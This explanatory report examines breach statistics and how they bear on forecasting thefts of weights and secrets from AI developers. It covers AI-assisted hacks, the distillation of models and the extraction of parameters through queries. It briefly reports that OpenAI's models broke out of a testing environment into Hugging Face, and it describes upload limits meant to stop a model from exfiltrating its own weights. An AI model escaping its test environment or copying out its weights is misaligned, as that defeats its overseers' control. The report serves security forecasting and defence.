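The most carefully sampled figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned with the Home Office. Interviewers questioned 2,112 randomly selected businesses between August and December 2025. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* notes that other surveys of this kind often leave out small organisations or collect answers only online.

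In the previous twelve months, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack. The share was 42% for firms with fewer than ten employees, 46% for those with 10 to 49, 65% for those with 50 to 249 and 69% for larger ones. Small firms may suffer fewer attacks or just notice fewer.

"Breach or attack" is a very broad term, though. It includes phishing, which here means that staff received a fraudulent email or arrived at a fraudulent website, even if nothing came of it. One large company told the interviewers that it blocks more than 1,000 phishing attempts a week. With narrower definitions, the figures fall quickly:

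| Event in the past year | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 43% | 69% |
| Phishing | 38% | 63% |
| Any cyber crime | 19% | 48% |
| Cyber crime other than phishing | 3% | 6% |
| Outsiders accessed files or networks | 1% | 3% |

Phishing counts as a crime in this table if somebody responded to the email or if the sender aimed it at that particular organisation.

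Among large businesses, phishing was about 20 times as common as access by an outsider. The survey has no category for the theft of a company's core secrets. If one in ten of those intrusions led to such a theft, which is only a guess, the rate would be 0.3% a year, about 1/200 of the phishing rate. Over five years, the formula for repeated risks gives a 99% chance of phishing, a 14% chance of an intrusion and a 1.5% chance of a theft. A forecast of "a breach" at an AI company based on the 69% figure is therefore mostly a forecast of phishing.

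The figures for rare events are also the least certain. Only 155 large businesses took part, so 3% is about five businesses, and the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 7%. The share of large businesses reporting a crime other than phishing was 16%, 15% and 6% in three successive years, ending with the latest. A forecaster would do better to use the three-year average of about 12% than to assume the latest figure will last.

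### The yearly chance of an incident

Researchers can also count publicly known incidents. The CISA-sponsored *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the US research firm Cyentia Institute, uses a commercial database of more than 150,000 incidents compiled from breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and similar sources. It estimates that a typical organisation's chance of at least one incident in a year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024.

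The chance depends heavily on size. The study gives a multiple of the typical chance for each range of revenue, and applying these multiples to 9.3% gives a rough yearly figure:

| Annual revenue | Multiple | Rough yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 million | 0.60 | 6% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.67 | 6% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.80 | 7% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.20 | 11% |
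| $10 billion to $100 billion | 2.49 | 23% |
| More than $100 billion | 3.46 | 32% |

These percentages are probably too high for small firms. Nobody knows how many organisations exist worldwide, so Cyentia divided by the number already in the incident database. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 firms have ever had a recorded incident, and 1,860 have one this year. The yearly rate is 9.3% if we divide by 20,000 but 1.9% if we divide by 100,000. Cyentia defends using the smaller group on the grounds that firms prone to future incidents have probably had one already, which is reasonable for a large, prominent company but not for a corner shop.

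The same choice changes how much company size seems to matter. In the table, the largest companies are about six times as likely to have an incident as the smallest. But when Cyentia compared incidents with the total number of firms in each size range, the largest had more than 1,000 times as many incidents per firm. Some of the difference arises because a giant company can have dozens of incidents in a year, which the table counts as one. The rest presumably comes from the small firms missing from the table because they have never had a recorded incident.

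In earlier work, the Cyentia Institute estimated that the 250 largest US firms each had about a 50% chance of a data breach each year, compared with 2% for small and mid-sized firms (reported in Claims Journal, 2020). Its *Information Risk Insight Study 20/20* found that just over 60% of the Fortune 1000, the thousand largest US companies by revenue, had at least one incident in a decade.

These two findings are consistent if the risk is very uneven across the thousand companies. If every company faced the same risk, 60% in ten years would imply only about 9% a year. With a 50% yearly chance, nearly all of the top 250 would have had an incident within the decade, and the other 750 would need a yearly chance of only about 6% to bring the total to 60%. A forecast for an AI developer could therefore change by a factor of eight depending on which group it resembles.

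### Has the risk been rising?

The evidence is mixed on whether breach rates have stayed steady. Cyentia's estimate nearly quadrupled in 16 years, and the number of incidents that became public rose from about 450 a quarter to about 3,000. But its researchers attribute part of the early rise to new laws that made companies disclose breaches, which would raise the count even if breaches were no more common. They link the rise since 2019 to *ransomware*, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ransomware is also harder to hide than a quiet theft.

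Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found no rise in the size or number of publicised US data breaches in the decade to September 2015. They studied 2,253 breaches for which a privacy charity had recorded the number of records exposed, and separated malicious breaches from accidents such as lost laptops. For each group, they fitted curves to the size and daily number of breaches over time, and scored the curves with a penalty for complexity. A flat line scored best every time. A typical malicious breach exposed about 3,100 records at both the start and the end of the decade. Breaches of half a million records or more showed no trend either.

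Edwards and colleagues attributed the alarming headlines of the time to chance variation in yearly totals. The security company Symantec had reported a 493% rise in the number of exposed records from 2012 to 2013, or 282% after a correction to one breach. When Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches with no trend, the total rose by about 282% in 17.6% of the year-to-year changes.

Sasha Romanosky of RAND studied about 12,000 incidents between 2004 and 2015 and reached a somewhat different conclusion. In an interview for NetDiligence's *Data Breach Costs* (2015), Romanosky said that data breaches were still increasing, but more slowly, while reported hacks had been increasing in recent years. Security Magazine gives Romanosky's counts as 64 reported incidents in 2012 and nearly 250 by 2014. The two studies may disagree because they counted different things. Edwards and colleagues included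 only breaches with a known number of exposed records, which would exclude a ransomware attack that stopped a factory without exposing anybody's data.

Edwards and colleagues suggest that attackers and defenders may have improved at about the same pace. If so, breach rates can stay stable and meaningful even as both sides adapt. Even if all of the rise in Cyentia's series is real, it averages about 9% a year, so using one year's rate to forecast the next would have caused much less error than choosing the wrong definition of a breach. This is fairly encouraging for short-term forecasts, but Cyentia's series ends in 2024 and the UK interviews ended in December 2025, so neither covers the surge in newly discovered flaws in 2026.

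### When one loss outweighs all the others

In *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (RAND, 2016), Romanosky found that a typical breach cost about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of the company's annual revenue. Romanosky concluded that companies have little financial reason to behave differently.

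A typical loss can be much smaller than the average loss, however. Cyentia reports a median loss of $603,000 for 2015 to 2024, but a few enormous losses raise the mean to $14 million.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead somebody with a short record. Suppose 99 out of every 100 breaches cost $200,000 and the other one costs $1 billion. The 99 ordinary breaches cost $19.8 million in total, so the big one costs about 50 times as much as all the others together. The true average is

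(99 × $0.2 million + $1,000 million) / 100 ≈ $10.2 million

Suppose an analyst has records of 50 breaches. The chance that none of them is a billion-dollar breach is 0.99^50, or about 61%, and the analyst would then calculate an average of $200,000, one fiftieth of the true figure. If the records include exactly one billion-dollar breach, the average is about $20 million, twice the true figure. No set of 50 records gives the true average, and most give one that is far too low.

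Real breaches come in many sizes instead of two. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 losses of personal data between 2000 and 2008, most of them in the US. For breaches affecting at least u = 70,000 people, they found that the chance of a breach affecting V people or more was

(u/V)^b, with b about 0.7

Since 10^0.7 is about 5, breaches at least ten times as large are about one fifth as common. Out of 1,000 breaches that each affect at least 70,000 people, about 200 affect at least 700,000, 40 affect at least 7 million, and 8 affect at least 70 million. With each tenfold increase in size, there are a fifth as many breaches, but each affects ten times as many people, so together they affect twice as many. The few largest breaches therefore account for most of the people affected.

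When b is below 1, the mathematical average is infinite. In practice the number of people whose data can be stolen is limited, but the recorded average still tends to rise as the record gets longer, because a longer period is more likely to include a giant breach. Maillart and Sornette calculate that the total grows roughly as time to the power 1/b. Doubling the length of the record multiplies the total by about 2.7, even if breaches are no more frequent.

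Edwards and colleagues fitted a different curve, the *log-normal*, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. The log-normal has a finite average, but its largest values look much like those of Maillart and Sornette's curve. The model gave a 16.2% chance of a malicious breach of at least 130 million records in the three years to September 2018. In 2016 Yahoo disclosed one theft of data from 500 million accounts and another from a billion, a figure it later raised to three billion. One such breach doesn't refute a 16.2% forecast, but Edwards and colleagues had noticed that their curve fitted worst above a million records, where accuracy matters most.

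Cost estimates are even more uncertain. The same researchers projected that US losses over those three years would total between about $4 billion and $179 billion, depending on which of two cost formulas they used.

Large companies seem to have more extreme losses. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 24% of insurance claims from companies with at least $2 billion in revenue were for $5 million or more, compared with 0.7% of claims from smaller ones. Part of the difference may be because large companies pay for their small incidents themselves instead of claiming for them. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS2020 Xtreme* (2020) looked only at extreme incidents and found a median loss of $47 million, with five losses of at least $1 billion.

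Maillart and Sornette also inferred that once intruders are inside an organisation, stealing many records takes about as much effort as stealing a few. A theft of model weights would be an extreme case, since one complete copy gives the thief nearly everything of value. For an AI developer, it makes more sense to estimate the likelihood of such a theft and the damage it would do separately than to multiply the expected number of breaches by an average past loss.

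### Errors in surveys and gaps in the record

Heavy tails also mean that a few answers can greatly change a survey's estimate. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examined loss estimates that came mostly from surveys of the public. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, that adds $50 to the average loss, or $10 billion when scaled up to 200 million people. In a US government survey of identity theft, researchers threw out two of roughly 5,000 answers as unreliable, and keeping them would have tripled the national estimate.

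Errors in reported losses don't cancel out, because firms can overstate a loss by any amount but can't report one below zero. Partly for this reason, DSIT stopped publishing the mean cost of cyber crime in its latest survey and now gives medians and percentiles. A few firms could also dominate the mean, and publishing it might identify them.

False reports cause a separate problem in surveys of rare events. Suppose 1% of firms have had secrets stolen, and 2% of the others wrongly say they have. A survey of 1,000 firms would find 10 real cases and about 20 false ones. Surveying 100,000 firms would not fix this, because about two thirds of the reported thefts would still be false. Florêncio and Herley also warn that victims may be more willing to respond than other people. If half of all victims answer but only a tenth of non-victims do, the ratio of victims to non-victims in the survey will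 be five times too high.

All of these errors tend to make cyber crime look worse than it is. But companies also miss some intrusions and keep quiet about others, which lowers the figures. Among UK businesses that had a breach or attack, only 40% told anybody outside the organisation about the most disruptive one. Edwards and colleagues cite informal surveys of security staff in which 60% to 89% of incidents went unreported, though they could not confirm these shares. If the shares are right, the true number of incidents is between 2.5 and 9 times the reported number.

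The gaps in the data also follow a pattern. By January 2015, 48 of the 50 US states had laws requiring organisations to disclose breaches of sensitive customer information. Researchers have so much data on stolen credit card numbers and medical files because of these laws, but the laws seldom cover trade secrets. Listed companies in the US must tell investors about incidents that matter to investors, but the company first judges which incidents those are. A company without public investors may not have to tell anyone.

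Suppose 5% of a group of companies lose core secrets in a year, half of those companies notice, and a fifth of the ones that notice say so publicly. The public record would then show a rate of

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5%

which is a tenth of the true rate. A similar calculation for stolen customer data would use a much higher chance of disclosure, so the record makes theft of secrets look rarer in comparison than it is.

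Loss estimates differ greatly even between public sources. Cyentia compared its usual data on 2024 incidents with incidents found by a news-monitoring service. The median loss was $950,000 in the usual data and $28.5 million in the news data, because journalists mostly write about major incidents. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* proposes judging security policy by the harm incidents cause, but describes how inconsistent data and widely varying cost estimates make this difficult.

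### Which companies resemble an AI developer?

The breach rate for all firms is a poor guide to the risk for a leading AI developer because most firms are tiny. The UK's overall figure of 43% is almost the same as the figure for businesses with fewer than ten employees. Such a rate mainly reflects shops, builders and small offices, few of which have anything a foreign government would want.

Large technology companies are a better match because they have many employees, complicated networks and valuable data, and criminals already know them well. Industry seems to matter less than size. Cyentia's multiple is 1.55 for the information sector and 3.46 for the largest companies in any sector. In the UK survey, the share of information and communication businesses that suffered a cyber crime fell from 43% to 22% in one year, but much of that fall could be chance because only 81 such businesses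 took part in the latest survey.

Cyentia's multiples imply that a developer with more than $1 billion in revenue has roughly a 10% to 30% chance each year of an incident that becomes public. Cyentia's older estimate for the biggest US firms would raise that to 50%. Most of these incidents would not involve core secrets. Revenue may be a misleading measure of size for an AI company, since its model weights could be worth far more to a thief than its current sales suggest.

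For theft by a government, the closest match is the group of companies that states already spy on, such as defence contractors and chip makers. Instead of a yearly rate, this group has a collection of cases, and three of them show the range:

- In January 2010 Google announced that attackers operating from China had broken into its network the previous month and stolen intellectual property. It said the attackers had also targeted at least 20 other large companies, only a few of which ever confirmed this.
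- In 2011 intruders stole information about the login tokens that the security company RSA sold to other organisations. About two months later, attackers used it in an attempt to break into the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, which said it had stopped them before they took anything important.
- In 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that hackers with links to China had been inside the network of the chip maker NXP from late 2017 to early 2020, looking for chip designs. The report appeared more than three years after the intrusion ended.

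These cases cover a theft that the victim announced, a failed attack through a supplier, and a long intrusion that the public learned about late. Like Ladish and Heim's examples, they can't be used to estimate how often organisations are breached. For that, researchers would have to list the likely targets in advance and follow all of them for years, including those that never reported anything. Even then the estimate would be a minimum, since spies typically go unnoticed for about four months, according to Kutscher's figures for 2025.

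Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* attributes more than $10 billion of losses to state-affiliated attackers in incidents that affected many organisations at once. This confirms that states can cause very large losses, but the figure is a poor measure of espionage, because a company whose secrets are stolen may have no financial loss to record.

### Why attention from a state breaks the averages

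Different attackers target different kinds of organisation. In the 2024 news data that Cyentia examined, the groups behind the most incidents at health organisations were mainly ransomware gangs. In the public sector, the top three were GhostEmperor, Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon, which Western researchers link to China. An average breach rate for all organisations combines attacks by all these groups, although a company that interests one of them may not interest the others.

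Persistence makes the difference larger. Suppose one serious attempt to break into a company has a 2% chance of success. A firm that faces one such attempt a year, from a criminal who then moves on, has a 2% yearly risk. If a state makes 50 attempts in a year and each has an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

Suppose 10 firms out of 1,000 get this treatment and the other 990 face one attempt each. The average yearly risk across all 1,000 is about 2.6%, barely higher than if no state were involved. The risk to the ten targeted firms is 64%, so even a perfectly measured average would understate it by a factor of about 25. Collecting data on more ordinary firms would make the average more precise but would not correct this error.

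The 64% is not a forecast for AI developers, because repeated attempts are not really independent. A company that discovers one attempt can block similar ones, and a defence that stops the first 20 may well stop the rest. Lockheed Martin's experience suggests that a prepared company can sometimes defeat a capable attacker. But a state can change its methods, wait for a new zero-day or attack through a supplier, and the defender has to keep succeeding for as long as the secret is worth stealing.

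Breach rates at large technology companies are a sensible starting point for estimating how often criminals will break into AI developers. They are closer to a minimum for the risk of theft by a state, and how far the true risk exceeds them depends on how much states want what AI developers have.

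## What has been taken from AI developers so far

No public report confirms that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading *closed model*, one whose developer does not release the weights. Thieves, leakers and friendly hackers have gained access to nearly everything else AI developers own, including staff messages, users' chats, source code, chip designs and the complete weights of less valuable models. The table sorts eleven cases since 2022 by what was accessed.

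| Reached | Developer and date | Way in |
|---|---|---|
| Staff messages | OpenAI, early 2023 | Not public |
| Staff messages, pay and sales records | Anthropic, October 2026 | A supplier's business software |
| Users' chats and secret keys | DeepSeek, January 2025 | A database left open |
| Users' contact details | OpenAI, November 2025 | An analytics supplier |
| Employees' devices | OpenAI, May 2026 | A shared software component |
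| Staff accounts and source code | OpenAI, July 2026 | Outside forum software and OpenAI's own sign-in system |
| Research secrets | Google, 2022–23 | An employee |
| Use of a restricted model | Anthropic, April 2026 | A contractor's credentials |
| Weights and source code | NovelAI, October 2022 | A break-in to its code store |
| Weights | Meta, March 2023 | Probably a researcher with access |
| Weights | Mistral, January 2024 | A customer's employee |

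The list is surely incomplete, and it mixes thefts with tests by researchers who meant no harm.

### Messages, accounts and code

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and took details of how the company designs its AI. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), it kept the breach private because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without government ties. Slashdot's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* notes that OpenAI didn't tell the police either. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024, and OpenAI had still not confirmed the details when ITPro published its article.

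Breach counts can easily miss a loss like this because customer data laws didn't require OpenAI to disclose it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at the company, worried that a state such as China could have got in just as easily.

Three years later, outsiders reached OpenAI's source code. On 25 July 2026 researchers at Hacktron, which CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes as a small firm in India, took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes the researchers' description of the breach. One employee's account was connected to the company's internal code, and the researchers used it to propose a harmless change, to prove they had access without reading anything sensitive. They reached the code less than 72 hours after their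 first discovery, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and paid the researchers $6,500 (Bradbury, 2026, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*). That is far quicker than the 43 days Verizon found for a typical organisation, and it supports the idea that a company can repair a service it runs itself very fast. But until the fix, anyone who had signed in to OpenAI's help forum was at risk of losing control of their ChatGPT account and any email or chat service connected to it, so a thief could have taken much more than Hacktron did.

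Hacktron had also found one of the flaws with an older version of Anthropic's model Claude, but couldn't turn it into a reliable attack. When Anthropic released a newer version, the researchers had a working attack overnight. OpenAI's risk of a break-in rose because another company released a product, and a forecast based on a yearly average from earlier data would not have included that increase.

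In October, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting body DOGE, got into some of Anthropic's internal systems. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Cathedral got in through business software that Anthropic used. The Washington Post saw a draft of Cathedral's findings, and 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's story, gives both companies' versions.

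Cathedral reached meeting notes, salaries, job offers and staff chats about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed Cathedral had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems and its model weights were untouched. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking some rules of the *bug bounty*, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

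The two accounts also time the attack from different starting points. Cathedral says its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in, while Anthropic says Cathedral had first spent several days failing to get in through Anthropic's own software. If so, Cathedral succeeded by going round Anthropic's own defences, which had held. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the findings for the Post and thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

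Users' data has leaked in simpler ways. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had left a database open to the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database within an hour of being told, but Wiz thought others had probably found it too. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that an intruder had taken the names and email addresses of some of its business users from Mixpanel, a company that analysed the use of OpenAI's website. In May 2026 an attack on TanStack, a collection of free code for building websites, reached the devices of OpenAI employees.

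### Secrets, access and weights

The best documented theft of research secrets was by Linwei Ding, then an engineer at Google. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023, while becoming involved with two Chinese technology companies. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. Google discovered the copying only in December 2023, about nineteen months after it began, when it learned that Ding had appeared at a conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

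Such secrets can be worth more than a model in the long run. Weights let a thief run one existing model, while knowing how to build and use a huge computer for AI helps with every later model. But the thief needs skilled engineers, a lot of chips and time to benefit from that knowledge.

In April 2026 outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. The Slop, a small news site relaying a Bloomberg report, says that members of an online group devoted to unreleased models used a contractor's credentials to get in on the day of the announcement. News Anarchist (2026), another small site, reports that they kept using the model for nearly two weeks for harmless things such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond a supplier's systems.

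Using a model is much less serious than having its weights, because the developer can cut off access by cancelling the credentials. Still, two weeks with a model that can build attacks might be enough for someone with worse intentions to do harm. The group also seems not to have needed much skill to get past a restriction that Anthropic had imposed for safety.

Three developers have lost complete weights:

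- NovelAI, a small company that sells a writing and image-making service, announced in October 2022 that somebody had broken into its code store. Its image model was soon circulating online.
- Meta gave approved researchers its language model LLaMA in February 2023. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta acknowledged that people had tried to get round its approval process, but said it would go on sharing its models with researchers.
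- Mistral, a French developer, lost a compressed copy of an older language model in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

Only NovelAI's loss definitely involved a break-in. Meta and Mistral had given copies to outsiders, which the developers of the most powerful closed models try hard to avoid. These cases therefore provide little evidence about how difficult it would be to steal the weights of such a model, but they do show that leaked copies stay in circulation.

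### How the intruders got in

In five of the eleven cases (45%), suppliers or contractors provided at least part of the way in. In three others, the person responsible had permission to use the material. The 2025 edition of Verizon's annual study found that outside companies played a part in 30% of breaches. With eleven cases, the true share for AI developers could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 77%, so there is no good evidence yet that they differ from other organisations in this respect.

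These cases support Lai and Spring's claim that attackers will target the ordinary parts of an AI system. A careful manager at a bank would recognise every route the attackers used. No case depended on tricking a model, and as far as is publicly known, none required a state's resources.

But researchers looking for publicity made the DeepSeek, Hacktron and Cathedral findings, and they had no reason to try anything harder once an easy route worked. A spy who wanted the model weights would have had to get from the sales system or the code store to the machines that hold them. The record doesn't show how hard that step is, because neither Hacktron nor Cathedral reached it.

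In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). This event fits none of the categories above, and breach statistics do not include incidents of this kind.

### Flaws in the software AI runs on

AI developers also depend on a lot of specialised software, and people are finding more flaws in it. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues) counts 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025. Over that period, the yearly number rose from 178 to 2,130, and the share of all CVEs rose from just under 1% to 4.4%. In 2025 the number of AI-related CVEs grew by about 35%, roughly twice as fast as the number of CVEs overall.

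Trend Micro, the security company behind the count, sells protection for AI systems and benefits if customers are worried, but its counting method matters more than its motive. A keyword search picked out possible entries and a language model checked them. Just over half of the entries concern graphics chips and the software that drives them, which people also use for games and scientific work. Google's narrower count, which covers flaws in AI-related programs, implies fewer than 600 for 2025, less than a third of Trend Micro's figure.

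As with other CVE totals, the number can rise simply because people look harder for flaws. AI-related entries nearly tripled in 2021, from 194 to 539, largely because Google audited TensorFlow, its own free software for building models.

The flaws look like those in ordinary software. Among the 664 entries with a recorded type, the most common was *cross-site scripting*, in which a web page runs code that an outsider has inserted. About 49% of the entries with severity scores were high or critical, close to the 46% that Lbath and colleagues found for all CVEs in 2025. This comparison is rough because nearly half of the AI entries had no score, but it doesn't suggest that AI software is much worse than other software.

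Flaw counts are rising fastest in the newest kinds of AI software. Flaws in software for AI agents rose from 74 in 2024 to 263 in 2025. Programs using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to other tools, had 95 flaws in 2025, after none the year before. In January 2026, before the surge in CVEs, Girnus and colleagues expected between 2,800 and 3,600 AI-related CVEs that year. If AI software has kept its 4.4% share, it already accounts for about 4,400 of the roughly 100,000 CVEs published by mid-November.

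A leading developer can't judge its own risk from this total, because it may not use most of the programs on the list, and the software it writes for itself rarely appears there. The total is a better guide to the risk for the developer's customers and suppliers, who run the same software as everyone else.

### Large files that nobody can take back

Weights are unusual among stolen data because they consist of a few very large files. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), stored at two bytes each, would have two terabytes of weights. Ding's 2,000 pages would be about six megabytes as plain text, so the weights would be over 300,000 times larger.

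The size gives defenders an advantage. Over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second, two terabytes take about four and a half hours to copy. But a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. To make copying take longer than 122 days, the median time that spies went undetected in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the developer has to keep the outward flow below

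2 × 10^12 bytes / (122 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 190,000 bytes a second

Limiting how fast data can leave a server may be practical, because a model's normal output is only text. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 40,000 bytes a second. At that rate, a thief would need 579 days to copy a two-terabyte model. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, proposes such limits mainly to stop an AI model from smuggling out its own weights, but the same arithmetic applies to a human thief.

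The protection has several weaknesses. A thief who controls 20 such servers can copy a different part of the weights from each and finish in 29 days. Storing each number in half a byte instead of two bytes cuts the time by another three quarters, to about a week, and the model usually works nearly as well despite the lost precision. Someone inside the building can avoid the network by copying the weights to a two-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket. The limit also doesn't protect research secrets, because a valuable training method might fit in one chat message.

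A theft of model weights is harder to recover from than most data thefts, because the developer can't cancel the weights. A bank can cancel a stolen card, and a company can reset passwords or change the keys to its servers. Someone who steals weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Hobbyists blended NovelAI's leaked image model into new models, which then spread further. Meta asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a program that downloaded the LLaMA weights, but by then people all over the world had copies.

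A stolen model loses value over time. If open-weight models stay about eight months behind closed ones, as Lbath and colleagues estimated, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model after about that long, and the thief will lose the advantage. This limits the commercial loss, but the thief could still do serious damage in those eight months or use the stolen model to help build the next one.

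### Five levels of protection

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, is the most detailed study of how to prevent such a theft. It lists 38 ways an attacker could get a model's weights, sorted into nine groups. These include running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, attacking suppliers, physically entering a building, and bribing or threatening employees. The researchers found real attacks in every group, though mostly from outside AI.

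The eleven cases above cover only part of RAND's list. None is publicly known to have involved a physical break-in, a bribe or tampering with hardware, all of which spies have used against other targets. A developer that defended only against the methods already used on AI developers would remain vulnerable to many of the methods on the list.

RAND defined five security levels by the attacker that each should usually stop:

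| Level | Attacker | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

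The more a model's weights are worth, the more an attacker can justify spending to steal them. If a model cost $1 billion to train, a state that stole it with a $10 million operation would get it for 1% of the training cost. An operation on the scale of level 5 would make no sense for most companies' secrets, but it could for a model that a government thought would decide a military or economic contest.

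For the higher levels, RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems and giving far fewer people access to them. It also recommended setting up programmes to detect disloyal staff, having outside testers attack the systems, and using *confidential computing*, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted even while a program is using it. Many of these measures already exist. But RAND judged that no developer could yet reach Level 5, which means stopping a leading state that made the theft a top priority, and that doing so would probably require new technology and help from national security agencies.

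Developers have since adopted some of this advice. In May 2025 Anthropic activated more than 100 security measures for its most capable model, including limits on outgoing data. It expected them to stop most criminals and corporate spies, but said they were not meant to cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. This is roughly RAND's level 3, except that Anthropic claimed less protection against insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's levels to measure security and recommended level 4 for models that could largely automate AI research.

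These were the companies' own descriptions of their aims. Hacktron's three researchers worked for under 72 hours with an AI model that anyone could rent. Their resources were close to RAND's level 2, yet they reached OpenAI's source code. Cathedral's effort against Anthropic was apparently not much larger. These cases don't show that the weights themselves have only level 1 protection, because a company can guard its weights far better than its help forum or its sales records. But every weakness in those other systems gives an intruder somewhere to start, and Ladish's remark that AI companies are "not yet there" still looks fair.

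### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who wants a model's capabilities may not need to steal its weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. A rival can do it too, without breaking into a server, by signing up as a customer and asking many questions.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of under 700 per account. An enthusiastic customer might easily reach that number, so a limit on each account would not have helped much.

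eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US security agencies later warned that six AI firms based in China had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The warning makes Anthropic's accusation more credible, but it isn't entirely independent evidence if the agencies relied on the developers' own account records. Those developers also compete with the firms they accuse.

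The cost can be low. At $20 per million tokens, 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $320,000. They would come to about 64 billion bytes of text, around 3% of the size of the weights in the earlier example, and would look like ordinary business traffic as they left the service.

It is harder to say how much of a model's ability the buyer gets. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but closer testing showed that the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and gained little on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover. This suggests that distilling a model captures much less of its ability than stealing the model would.

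Newer results are less reassuring. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples produced with its own model R1, and they became much better at mathematics. Many of the examples included written reasoning before the answer. DeepSeek could use that reasoning because it owned R1, whereas developers of closed models usually hide most of their models' reasoning from customers.

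That makes any leak of the reasoning valuable. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the security firm Xint had found a flaw in an OpenAI service that let Xint's researchers carry reasoning from one model to another. The flaw could have made copying cheaper, although Xint's finding doesn't show that a rival had used it. A developer can fix a conventional vulnerability like this one, but it can't prevent copying through a model's answers without closing the business, because answering questions is the product.

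Queries can even reveal a model's weights, though so far only a small part of them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. One layer is not enough to run a model, but the result shows that limiting people to queries protects a model's weights less reliably than locking a file protects its contents.

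Breach statistics have no good counterpart for this kind of copying. The closest is probably scraping, in which a program copies a public website page by page, but breach surveys seldom count it. A forecast that covers only the theft of a model's weights will leave out distillation, the form of copying that AI developers have reported most often. If the forecast counts every distillation campaign as a compromise, the yearly rate for the leading developers will be close to 100%, and the forecaster will have to estimate separately how much each campaign took.

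## Can a flaw in a trained model be patched?

Strangers can distill a model because it answers their queries, and anyone who can get text into a model's input can also try to trick it. A developer that learns of a jailbreak or a prompt injection can usually block that attack. The number of similar attacks that still work afterwards matters more for a forecast.

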